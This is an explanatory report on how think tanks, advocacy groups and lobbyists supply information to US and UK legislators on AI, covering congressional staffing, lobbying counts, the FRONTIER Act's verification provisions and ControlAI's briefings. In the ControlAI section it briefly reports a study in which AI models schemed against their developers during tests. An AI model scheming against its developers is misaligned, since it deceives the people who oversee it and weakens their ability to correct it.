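# Think tanks and advocacy groups in AI policy: what they do for legislators and where their technical coverage is thin

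## Why legislators need help with AI, and who offers it

Think tanks and advocacy groups are private organisations that try to shape public policy. Think tanks work mainly through research and advice, while advocacy groups rely mainly on briefings, campaigns and public pressure. Few legislators or their staff have a technical background, so those who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rely on both, along with companies and lobbyists. Much of the information they get about AI therefore comes through intermediaries, people or organisations that pass on research findings they did not produce.

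By June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, or about 28 per state, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Most bills in American legislatures never become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' workload than of new regulation. Members of Congress also have AI proposals to consider. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a nearly 270-page bill on the most advanced AI systems. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would require chatbots to verify their users' ages.

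### Staff and time

Federal law allows a member of the House of Representatives 18 permanent employees and up to four more on part-time or similar terms. The average office has 15 staff, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. About eight of them work in Washington and the rest in the member's home district. These numbers are close approximations because Petersen counted names in the House telephone directory. Some of the Washington staff handle scheduling, press and letters, which leaves a few to cover every subject Congress legislates on. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes their portfolios as "mile-wide".

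Legislative assistants, the usual title for staff who handle a group of policy subjects, earned a median of $78,605 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. AI companies pay far more for technical skill and also offer shares. Congressional staff also leave quickly. In *State of the Congress*, written for the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains and studies congressional offices, Goldschmidt (2017) reported that no position in a committee or a member's own office had a median tenure above four years. A staffer who learns enough about AI to question a company closely may well have left before the next bill arrives.

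Congress is supposed to keep its specialists on committee staffs, which is where the House has cut deepest. House committees employed 1,891 people in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38%. Most of the fall came in a single year, when Petersen's series drops from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Senate is better staffed. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) reports 6,019 Senate staff of all kinds in 2022, or about 60 per senator, while the House had about 21 per member. State legislatures, where most AI bills are, usually have smaller staffs with less technical expertise than Congress. Many sit for only a few months a year, and the Texas legislature does most of its work in five months out of every 24.

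British offices are smaller still. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, sets the staffing budget to cover a "notional" office of five full-time staff, according to a written answer to Parliament (Nichols, 2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*). IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* puts the 2026-27 budget at £276,540, or £296,080 in London, and an MP can spend part of it on a research service shared by several offices. Median staff pay is £30,900, though part-time contracts lower that figure (Nichols, 2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members*).

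Many MPs use the budget to employ more than five people, and some employ ten or more, but the extra staff do not necessarily work on legislation. In the Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority's *IPSA’s Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27* (2026), IPSA's chief executive told MPs that casework, the help MPs give individual constituents, had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election. The size of the increase is unknown because IPSA has no reliable workload data across the 650 offices. Backbench MPs do have one advantage over members of Congress, which is that they mainly have to scrutinise bills rather than write them, because civil servants develop most policy in a parliamentary system.

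The most often cited figures on how well served congressional staff feel come from Goldschmidt's 2016 survey of senior staff. Of about 130 who answered the question, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislative branch "very important" for their chamber. On their satisfaction with that access, 24% were "very satisfied" and 44% "somewhat satisfied", together about two-thirds. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, repeated the 81% and the 24% in a 2023 report on scientific advice for Congress but left out the 44%. It also left out the words "within the legislative branch", which makes the result seem to cover expertise from any source. The survey was not about AI, and some respondents ran press operations or district offices.

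In a later round of the survey, staff were more satisfied than in 2022 on nearly every measure of Congress's capacity. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reported that the share "very satisfied" with nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and late 2023. The Fulcrum's *How to fix Congress* described the same change as more than a doubling. If both refer to the same share, it began below 20% and ended below 40%. Only 138 of more than 2,700 invited staff (5%) replied, so even a large shift could partly reflect who chose to answer. In the same survey, 81% said the demands of the job overwhelmed them.

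Lack of time may matter as much as lack of expertise. In 2016, only 6% of those surveyed were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, which tied for the lowest score among the aspects that concern lawmaking itself. Even an excellent 80-page report does little for an office that short of time unless someone summarizes it. Some officials now use AI for this. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers* for Axios, reported that 27% of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by the consultancy Penta Group said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. AI is now as common a source for them as experts and web searches.

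### What a legislator has to find out

Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. He told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him with much the same request: "my boss wants to do something on AI". These staffers lack several things, and different organisations are good at supplying each.

Legislators considering the age-verification bill need three kinds of information. Problem information covers how serious the problem is, including how many children use chatbots, how often a conversation does harm, and how bad the harm is. Technical information covers how a technology or a policy operates. For example, a company can check an age by asking for an identity document or by estimating it from a face, and each method has an error rate, a cost and consequences for privacy. To pass the bill, legislators also need political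 information, which covers who will support or oppose it among colleagues, companies, campaigners and voters at home.

Legislators can get problem information and political information more easily than technical information. Campaigners have reason to bring them the worst cases, and people with a stake in a bill volunteer their support or opposition. Technical information is harder to produce, and for AI, much of it is held by the firms that the law would regulate. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, the chip designer, which employs many people who understand chips but earns its revenue from the sales that export rules restrict. A legislator who asks Nvidia how such a rule would work may get an accurate answer that leaves out whatever would hurt sales. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says legislators need a broker who can help them "understand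 what they’re not being told".

A legislator needs a few terms even to ask the question. A model is the computer program a developer produces by training software on large amounts of data; in a chatbot, it is the part that writes the answers. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, often something dangerous such as breaking into a computer network. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose the label as more capable ones appear.

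### Types of organisation and their legal forms

The organisations that offer help differ in what they produce, what the law lets them do, and what happens when the evidence is inconvenient. A think tank mainly produces policy research and advice for decision-makers. An advocacy group mainly tries to get a chosen policy adopted. A trade association represents the firms in an industry. For example, the Data Center Coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic. A lobbyist is a person paid to influence officials on behalf of an employer or client, and may work for any of these organisations. A super PAC (political action committee) raises and spends money on elections.

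| Type | Main product | Usual US legal form | Freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Policy research and advice | 501(c)(3) charity, or part of a university | Wide on paper; donors and political allies can narrow it |
| Advocacy group | Pressure for a chosen policy | 501(c)(4), often with a 501(c)(3) sister body | Narrow, since the goal comes before the research |
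| Trade association | A common position for an industry | 501(c)(6) | Narrow, since member firms pay for it and govern it |
| Lobbyist | Argument, information and contacts for a client | Individual, registered if above a legal threshold | Almost none in the client's name |
| Super PAC | Election advertising | Political committee registered with the Federal Election Commission | Hardly arises, as it does little research |

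The numbers refer to paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the broad sense, which includes schools, churches and research institutes. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the organisation may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and by default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. Because nobody has defined "substantial" precisely, many charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may then spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on charitable purposes and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

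A think tank that is a charity can publish a study endorsing a particular bill, and the study need not count towards the numerical limit on lobbying if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing is also exempt. The exemption for studies does not require technical depth, so a paper with three pages on how a technology works and thirty on how to regulate it could qualify.

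A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit for its purpose. It can also take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it generally does not have to name them publicly. Many groups, such as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, run a charity and a 501(c)(4) under a shared name, so that the charity publishes the research and the 501(c)(4) lobbies for the bill. Readers who see only the shared name will not always know which of the two produced a document.

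Super PACs can accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and must disclose their donors. They may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public filing can name the organisation without showing who funded it.

The rules are different in England and Wales, where a charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose, but cannot exist for a political purpose and must never back a party or candidate. A think tank registered as an educational charity has to keep its research balanced enough to inform people rather than steer them to a conclusion it chose in advance. Groups that find this too restrictive can set up as ordinary non-profit companies, which can campaign freely but don't get a charity's tax advantages.

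Every 501(c)(3) must stay out of election campaigns, so one with firm views on regulation can still truthfully call itself nonpartisan. Those views don't make its facts wrong. Lobbyists visit the same offices year after year and may lose access if they mislead a staffer, so they have a reason to be accurate in what they say, and the greater risk is that they leave out relevant facts.

### The number of AI lobbyists

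Of all these people, the US government keeps the closest record of lobbyists. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person has to register after making more than one contact with officials for a client, if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time working for that client over three months. Quarterly reports then list the issues they lobbied on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen study of those reports, found 3,570 people who had lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That is 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active in 2025, and almost seven for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, although lobbyists also contact government agencies.

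Since one lobbyist often serves several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and corporate trade groups accounted for 82% of them, and unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients for the remaining 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business group, had the most AI lobbyists with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the accounting-software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Most of the corporate activity came from outside the software industry. For example, the American Hospital Association and Walmart each had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Nvidia.

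These figures count people who mentioned a subject, so they are a poor measure of effort. A lobbyist who raised AI once in a year of work on hospital payments counts the same as one who lobbied only on AI. The search terms also included data centres and self-driving vehicles, though 90% of the lobbyists matched because their filings named AI itself. The search missed anyone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres. It also missed think-tank researchers who spend less than a fifth of their time briefing congressional staff, because they don't have to register. The 82% therefore describes only registered lobbying, and the corporate share of everything legislators hear about AI may be lower.

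Tanglis and O'Grady's count of lobbyists suggests that on almost any AI question, a congressional office will hear from companies without having to look for them. Spending figures from Transformer also support this. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, on all subjects together, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. Public Citizen wants Congress to regulate AI, and Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their count cannot establish that, because companies also hire more lobbyists when legislation looks likely, and a divided Congress fails to pass bills on many subjects.

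Nobody can produce a British equivalent of this count because the UK's statutory register covers only consultant lobbyists, who work for outside clients, and only when they contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. A company's own staff can meet backbench MPs without appearing in it.

### Organisations that are hard to place

A think tank is defined by what it produces and an advocacy group by what it wants, so one organisation can be both. 80,000 Hours calls the lines between them "blurry in practice". In doubtful cases, it helps to ask what the organisation would do with a finding that weakened the case for its favourite policy.

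RAND, a non-profit research corporation in California, counts as a think tank because of what it produces, but it does much of its work under contract to the US government, including in research centres it runs for the armed forces. Government clients choose the questions and can restrict who reads the results. The contracts mainly constrain which questions RAND studies, because federal rules require such centres to work objectively and without conflicts of interest, and RAND has no members to satisfy or campaign to win. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is legally part of Georgetown University, but it also counts as a think tank because its researchers write more for officials than for other scholars and it maintains AGORA, a database on AI governance.

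The Foundation for American Innovation is open about its conservative leaning. It runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. This kind of training is hard to classify as either research or campaigning. The foundation's politics get it heard in Republican offices that might not listen to a university centre, and Hammond says the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right. A shared outlook still allows disagreement with particular companies, as Hammond's remarks about Nvidia suggest.

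The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is hard to classify because technology companies are among its funders. It is a 501(c)(3) that publishes policy research, generally in favour of new technology and light regulation. People confuse it with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had 45 AI lobbyists in 2025, but the two are governed differently. If ITIF published a paper that annoyed a corporate donor, it would risk only the donation, whereas a trade association that did the same would be defying the firms that run it. ITIF is therefore a think tank, though an experienced staffer could often predict its conclusions on regulation.

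The AI Now Institute approaches AI policy from the opposite side to ITIF. It began at New York University and publishes long research reports, most of which argue that a few technology companies hold too much power over AI. It produces research as a think tank does, but its purpose is advocacy. It would be surprising to see AI Now publish a study that found this concentration of power harmless, or ITIF publish one that praised strict licensing. Since both groups reach predictable conclusions, it seems more consistent to call both of them think tanks with a known position than to deny the label only to AI Now.

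ControlAI, which started in Britain, campaigns for laws to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It is an advocacy group because it settled on that aim before approaching any legislators. But the label doesn't fully describe its work, since its staff spend much of their time explaining to parliamentarians how AI systems work and what their developers say about the dangers. For an MP with five staff, this may be the longest technical conversation about AI that anyone has offered.

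Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with allied super PACs, to help elect candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Legislators learn from it that someone is prepared to spend money in their next election over how they vote on AI, but they learn almost nothing about how AI works.

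## What think tanks supply: research, testimony and draft law

Think tanks can do little to help legislators win elections, and few have members who could write to an office in large numbers. Congressional staff still ask them for advice, invite them to testify and use their drafts. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes lobbying as free help for legislators who already want what the outside group wants. Political scientists had trouble explaining think tanks' role when they saw lobbying mainly as buying votes or changing minds. The paper is about lobbyists in general, but think tanks are among the cases it tries to explain.

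### Help for legislators who already agree

In 1963, Bauer, Pool and Dexter reported in a study of American trade policy that lobbyists concentrated on legislators who already strongly supported them. This is hard to explain as vote buying, because those legislators would vote the right way without payment. Hall and Deardorff also cite an estimate that farm groups won votes during the 1985 farm bill debate by raising their contributions by only $180, an oddly low price. Persuasion explains the pattern no better, because lobbyists who hoped to change minds would go to undecided legislators. Even for them, a long report would seem unnecessary, because they need only enough information to vote yes or no, and colleagues and party leaders already supply it.

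In Hall and Deardorff's model, legislators have to work to influence policy, by drafting, negotiating and recruiting colleagues as well as by voting. They have too little time and staff for everything they want to do, and they care about several policies at once, some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues. An outside group can therefore achieve more by adding to the capacity of a friendly office than by arguing with a hostile one. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy. It consists of policy analysis, political intelligence (such as who will support a bill) and labour.

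Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends ten of them on AI. A think tank saves it five hours by writing a speech on AI that the member had already decided to give. Hall and Deardorff assume that an office divides any saved time in the same proportions as its existing time. Only half an hour then goes back into AI, and the rest goes to the member's other issues, such as farming and veterans. An office that spends 60 hours a week on AI would put three of the five hours back into it. In general, if an office gives a share *a* of its time to an issue, saving it *S* hours adds *a* × *S* hours of work on that issue, so a group adds the most work on its issue by helping its most committed allies.

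Most help works more like a matching grant, because only the member's office can introduce an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague. If the think tank adds an hour of work for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's ten hours produce 20 hours of work, which makes AI a better use of its time than before. If the office then moves five hours from other subjects to AI, the total rises to 30, even though the legislator's beliefs haven't changed.

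Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will help their allies, especially the most committed, and leave opponents alone. Groups will seldom help uncommitted legislators, who might waste the effort. Among equally committed allies, they will favour those who can get the most done, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. They also expect legislators to welcome like-minded groups that have no money or votes to offer, as is usually the case with think tanks.

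Some of these predictions restate patterns other researchers had already found, so they are weak evidence for the theory. Hall and Deardorff also predict that outside help makes allies work more on an issue, which is a harder test. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

Those conditions may be fairly common in AI policy. Hammond, at the Foundation for American Innovation, helps staffers who know only that "my boss wants to do something on AI", although the theory implies that outside groups would mostly keep away from members who are not yet anyone's allies on the subject. These staffers may share his general politics, but their bosses have no position on AI to subsidise, so whoever helps the staffers also helps to decide what the members will want.

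### From a vague instruction to a hearing

The staffer first needs a memo that explains the problem, the current law and the people it affects. A public example is the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act with state laws on frontier models. It identifies the provisions on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification as the most important for many AI companies. This saves an office from reading the whole draft, but which provisions are highlighted depends on the intended reader. A trade union would probably have started with the section requiring employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

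Think tanks also compare policy options for legislators. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, compares three proposals for who could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Under the June draft, attorneys general would ask a court for an order. Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or deter the release, while OpenAI proposed only an advisory role for government. Without knowing how a tester would establish that a model is dangerous, a staffer can explain these options in two minutes and a member can choose one based on how much he or she trusts courts, agencies and companies.

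Lists of policy options usually come with a recommendation, and Fathom's favours licensed verifiers. It judges OpenAI's plan the weakest at keeping the company that builds a model separate from whoever tests it. A legislator who saw only this list would miss two options that other groups support: leaving the matter to the states and stopping building such models altogether.

If the member sits on a relevant committee, the office can then press for a hearing. Think tanks suggest witnesses, including their own staff, and draft questions for members to ask. Writing good questions takes more technical knowledge than writing a menu of policy options. In a hearing on age checks for chatbots, a company asked whether it takes child safety seriously will simply say yes. A member would learn more by asking how often its software mistakes a 15-year-old's face for an adult's, whose faces it used to measure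 that, and how long it keeps the images.

### Researchers at congressional hearings

Hearings also leave a public record of whom Congress chose to hear. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018, at which 755,540 witnesses appeared. Of the 732,021 witnesses with an identifiable affiliation, 8.45% came from think tanks or universities, 25% were federal officials, and 17% came from corporations, trade associations and farm groups combined.

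The figure for think tanks alone must be lower than 8.45%, because Ban and colleagues put them, including partisan institutes, in the same category as universities. Non-profits, including campaigners such as the Environmental Defense Fund, are a separate category and account for another 7.5%. Researchers' share has grown gradually since 1960, but Congress now hears only about a fifth as many witnesses in total as it did in the late 1970s.

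Ban and colleagues also used transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 to measure how much "analytical" information each type of witness gave, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could disprove, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. There were too many transcripts to read closely, so they counted keywords. Their list combined words that a standard text-analysis dictionary links to thinking, words that committee members often use when asking for information, and words with similar stems. They calculated the share of each witness's words that were on the list, then compared types of witness after adjusting for the committee, the issue, the period and features of the hearing.

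Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 32 keywords over an average testimony of about 1,900 words. The ranking is plausible, but the difference is not large.

A keyword count cannot show whether a witness was right, because two witnesses can draw opposite conclusions from the same test of an AI model in much the same vocabulary. It also cannot separate technical analysis from legal or economic analysis, so a lawyer who compares liability rules might score as highly as an engineer who explains how the test worked. It doesn't measure usefulness either. A mother describing what a chatbot wrote to her son would probably score low, though her testimony might be the most important evidence of the day. The result therefore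 supports the claim that researchers reason aloud more than most witnesses, but it doesn't establish that they explain the technology.

Committees call a higher proportion of researchers when they are not considering a bill. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the incentives of the committee's chair, who has the final say over most invitations. Before a bill exists, the chair has nothing to defend and is free to learn. Once the committee is considering a particular bill, its members want to know who supports it and who will be angry, and they want witnesses who can help make the case, so they call more trade associations, unions and membership groups. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Ban and colleagues inferred what committees intended from whether a bill was attached to the hearing. Corporate witnesses are also more common when there is no bill, so a desire for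 disinterested analysis can't fully explain the pattern.

The timing matters for technical advice because committees are most open to public testimony from researchers while the options are still broad. By the time there is a specific clause to examine in detail, committees have begun to favour other witnesses.

When the president's party does not control the House, House committees invite fewer federal officials and fill part of the gap with researchers, whose share rises by two percentage points from an average of 9.3%. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and Donald Trump remains president, so think tanks can expect more invitations from January if the old pattern holds. However, the two House committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment called fewer researchers after it closed,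 which suggests that a committee needs some expertise of its own to find outside experts.

### Draft text and comments

Think tanks can also help draft bills. In Congress, nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber turn a member's idea into legal language, and an outside group's draft gives the lawyers a structure and definitions to start from. The definitions deserve the most attention because they determine whom the law covers.

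In Britain, government lawyers write most bills, so think tanks are more likely to supply ideas for legislation than draft text. A clear example comes from outside AI. In 2020 Policy Exchange, a London think tank, recommended creating a Director for Academic Freedom at the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England. Ministers adopted the idea in a policy paper the next year. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 then created the role almost as proposed, with the title Director for Freedom of Speech and Academic Freedom.

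After a draft appears, outside groups read it line by line and ask for changes. When a group likes a bill's aim, its comments are a subsidy to the sponsor, much as Hall and Deardorff describe, because the sponsor doesn't have to find the mistakes alone. Groups that dislike part of a bill also comment, and they can offer public support in return for a change, which is closer to a trade, though without campaign money. The Great American AI Act attracted both kinds of comment.

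### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on June 4, 2026, and asked for comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte, a Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI who led the House's task force on the subject. Hall and Deardorff would expect outside groups to help a legislator like him, who is committed to the issue and well placed to act on it. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), credits no outside organisation, so anyone tracing the draft's origins has to compare it with earlier proposals.

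The clearest match is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The IVO would check whether the developer follows its published safety plan and whether the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

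Fathom had promoted this arrangement, under the same name, before the draft appeared. Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the bill builds on a model she and her colleagues at Fathom developed a decade ago. Fathom says it has spent two years on the idea. Hadfield and Fathom both have an interest in claiming credit, but the shared name and licensing scheme make the claim convincing.

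Hadfield also describes the IVO's work as a crash test of the AI system itself. Obernolte's office describes a less demanding audit of compliance and assessment of the developer's plans and procedures, and its summary doesn't mention tests of the model. Hadfield's own argument helps explain the difference. She wants to license private verifiers partly because adequate tests do not yet exist, and she hopes a paid market will produce them. Fathom has given Congress a fairly complete design for the institution, including who issues licences and who can revoke them, but others still have to invent the method of measurement. Leaving the method out of the law may be sensible, since a test written into it would soon be out of date. But legislators who vote for the IVO will do so before anyone can show them the technical content of its procedure.

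Other parts of the draft came from inside government. The draft would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and give it $100 million a year for three years. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces that provision to recommendations from the task force that Obernolte co-led. The duty to publish safety plans resembles laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed.

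The most disputed clause was on pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models. Trump had backed the idea before the draft, demanding a single federal standard in November 2025 and issuing an executive order on it a month later, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called restricting states "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also objected.

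After seven weeks of revisions, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office shows how much they changed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
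| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| How the government could stop a model | Attorneys general ask a court for an injunction | The Commerce Secretary can issue a temporary emergency order |
| Which state laws it overrides | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

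The sponsors also changed the definition of the "large" developers that must publish a safety plan. The June bill defined them by revenue alone. The July bill defines them as developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A young company that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on its models would have been exempt under the June bill but would be covered under the July one. Few members of Congress would notice the change without help, though it might be the most important line in the bill for such a company.

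Public Knowledge now supports the bill. In *ICYMI*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, Trahan credits the group's criticism with improving the text and says the narrower pre-emption clause answers its main concern. As the bill's sponsor, Trahan has an interest in appearing responsive, but the dates, the two texts and the group's change of position are consistent with her account.

Trahan's office also gathered praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*, including Fathom, the Institute for Law & AI, Encode AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond, who gave the foundation's endorsement, liked the bill's focus on a handful of companies and its use of outside verifiers, which he thought could adapt faster than fixed rules. Several of the other organisations also made requests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force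 until their federal replacements were ready, and it asked for clearer auditing provisions. Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, before a catastrophe is imminent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a more basic objection, about how the bill defines an "acceptable" level of catastrophic risk. A developer meets that standard if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The group points out that the first decision to release a risky model would therefore depend on a cost-benefit analysis by the company that wants to release it. An IVO would review that judgement for the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could step in if a catastrophe were imminent. But the definition includes no method for weighing a possible disaster against benefits such as faster drug discovery, and no agreed method exists.

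The rest of the June draft became a set of smaller bills. Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At that time, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, which was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and possibly a December vote on a combined package.

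The bill's text is still changing. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that would make the federal rules a floor, letting states keep more protective laws. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would meet much of what the bill's critics asked for in June, but it would give technology companies less of the single national standard they have lobbied for. Unless Congress passes the bill before new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

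## What advocacy groups supply: briefings and campaigns

Obernolte and Trahan had already decided to write a law on frontier models when outside groups began commenting on their draft. Most legislators have not decided to write such a law, and advocacy groups spend much of their effort on these uncommitted members. ControlAI, the British campaign against superintelligence, contacted parliamentarians whether or not they had shown an interest in AI. This looks like a poor strategy under Hall and Deardorff's theory, but ControlAI is betting that these legislators are uncommitted because nobody has explained the problem to them.

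### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff emailed parliamentarians, wrote again to those who didn't reply, and asked the people they met who else might be interested. García Martínez (2025) recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

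One campaigner judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Typically, they had used a chatbot now and then for a simple task such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" These are her impressions from before the summer of 2025, and parliamentarians have had plenty of reason to learn about AI since then. About one in three of those she met agreed to back ControlAI's public statement.

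*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later account by García Martínez, covers twice as many meetings. She counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. By then, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. She gives no new estimate of how much the lawmakers knew about AI, so the 80 to 85% applies only to the first 70 or so.

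A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens by showing a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. She uses the statement because a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to make that claim. She then explains that developers train AI models on data rather than programming them line by line, and that even experts understand little of what happens inside them. For evidence, she describes a study in which models schemed against their developers in tests. She also points out that engineers must show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before anyone uses it.

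García Martínez advises other campaigners to leave out dense technical detail, because parliamentarians won't make an argument in public if they can't remember it. This is sensible for a campaign that wants signatures and speeches, but it limits what a legislator can do with the briefing. The bridge comparison is a good reason to make developers prove that their models are safe, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier models of calculating the load on a bridge. An MP who wanted to turn the comparison into a clause in a bill would need another, longer conversation about testing.

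### From signatures to an amendment

The four-sentence statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a ban. ControlAI has since begun arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence, as have some of its supporters, but a parliamentarian's signature on the statement is not evidence that they support a prohibition.

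Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, according to García Martínez. Numbers then grew steadily until 40 or 50 had signed, and faster once supporters began introducing their colleagues. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition. The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates the next month, one of them on an international moratorium.

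The most concrete result came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of severe harm to infrastructure, national security or human life. The House had not considered it by early May. A minister with this power would still need someone to judge whether a particular model was likely to cause such harm, and how quickly.

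### How well the campaign worked

Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI, which uses them to raise money. They have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these parliamentarians would have taken up the subject anyway. Those who accept a meeting with an AI campaign are probably more curious than those who ignore the email. García Martínez gives some credit to outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

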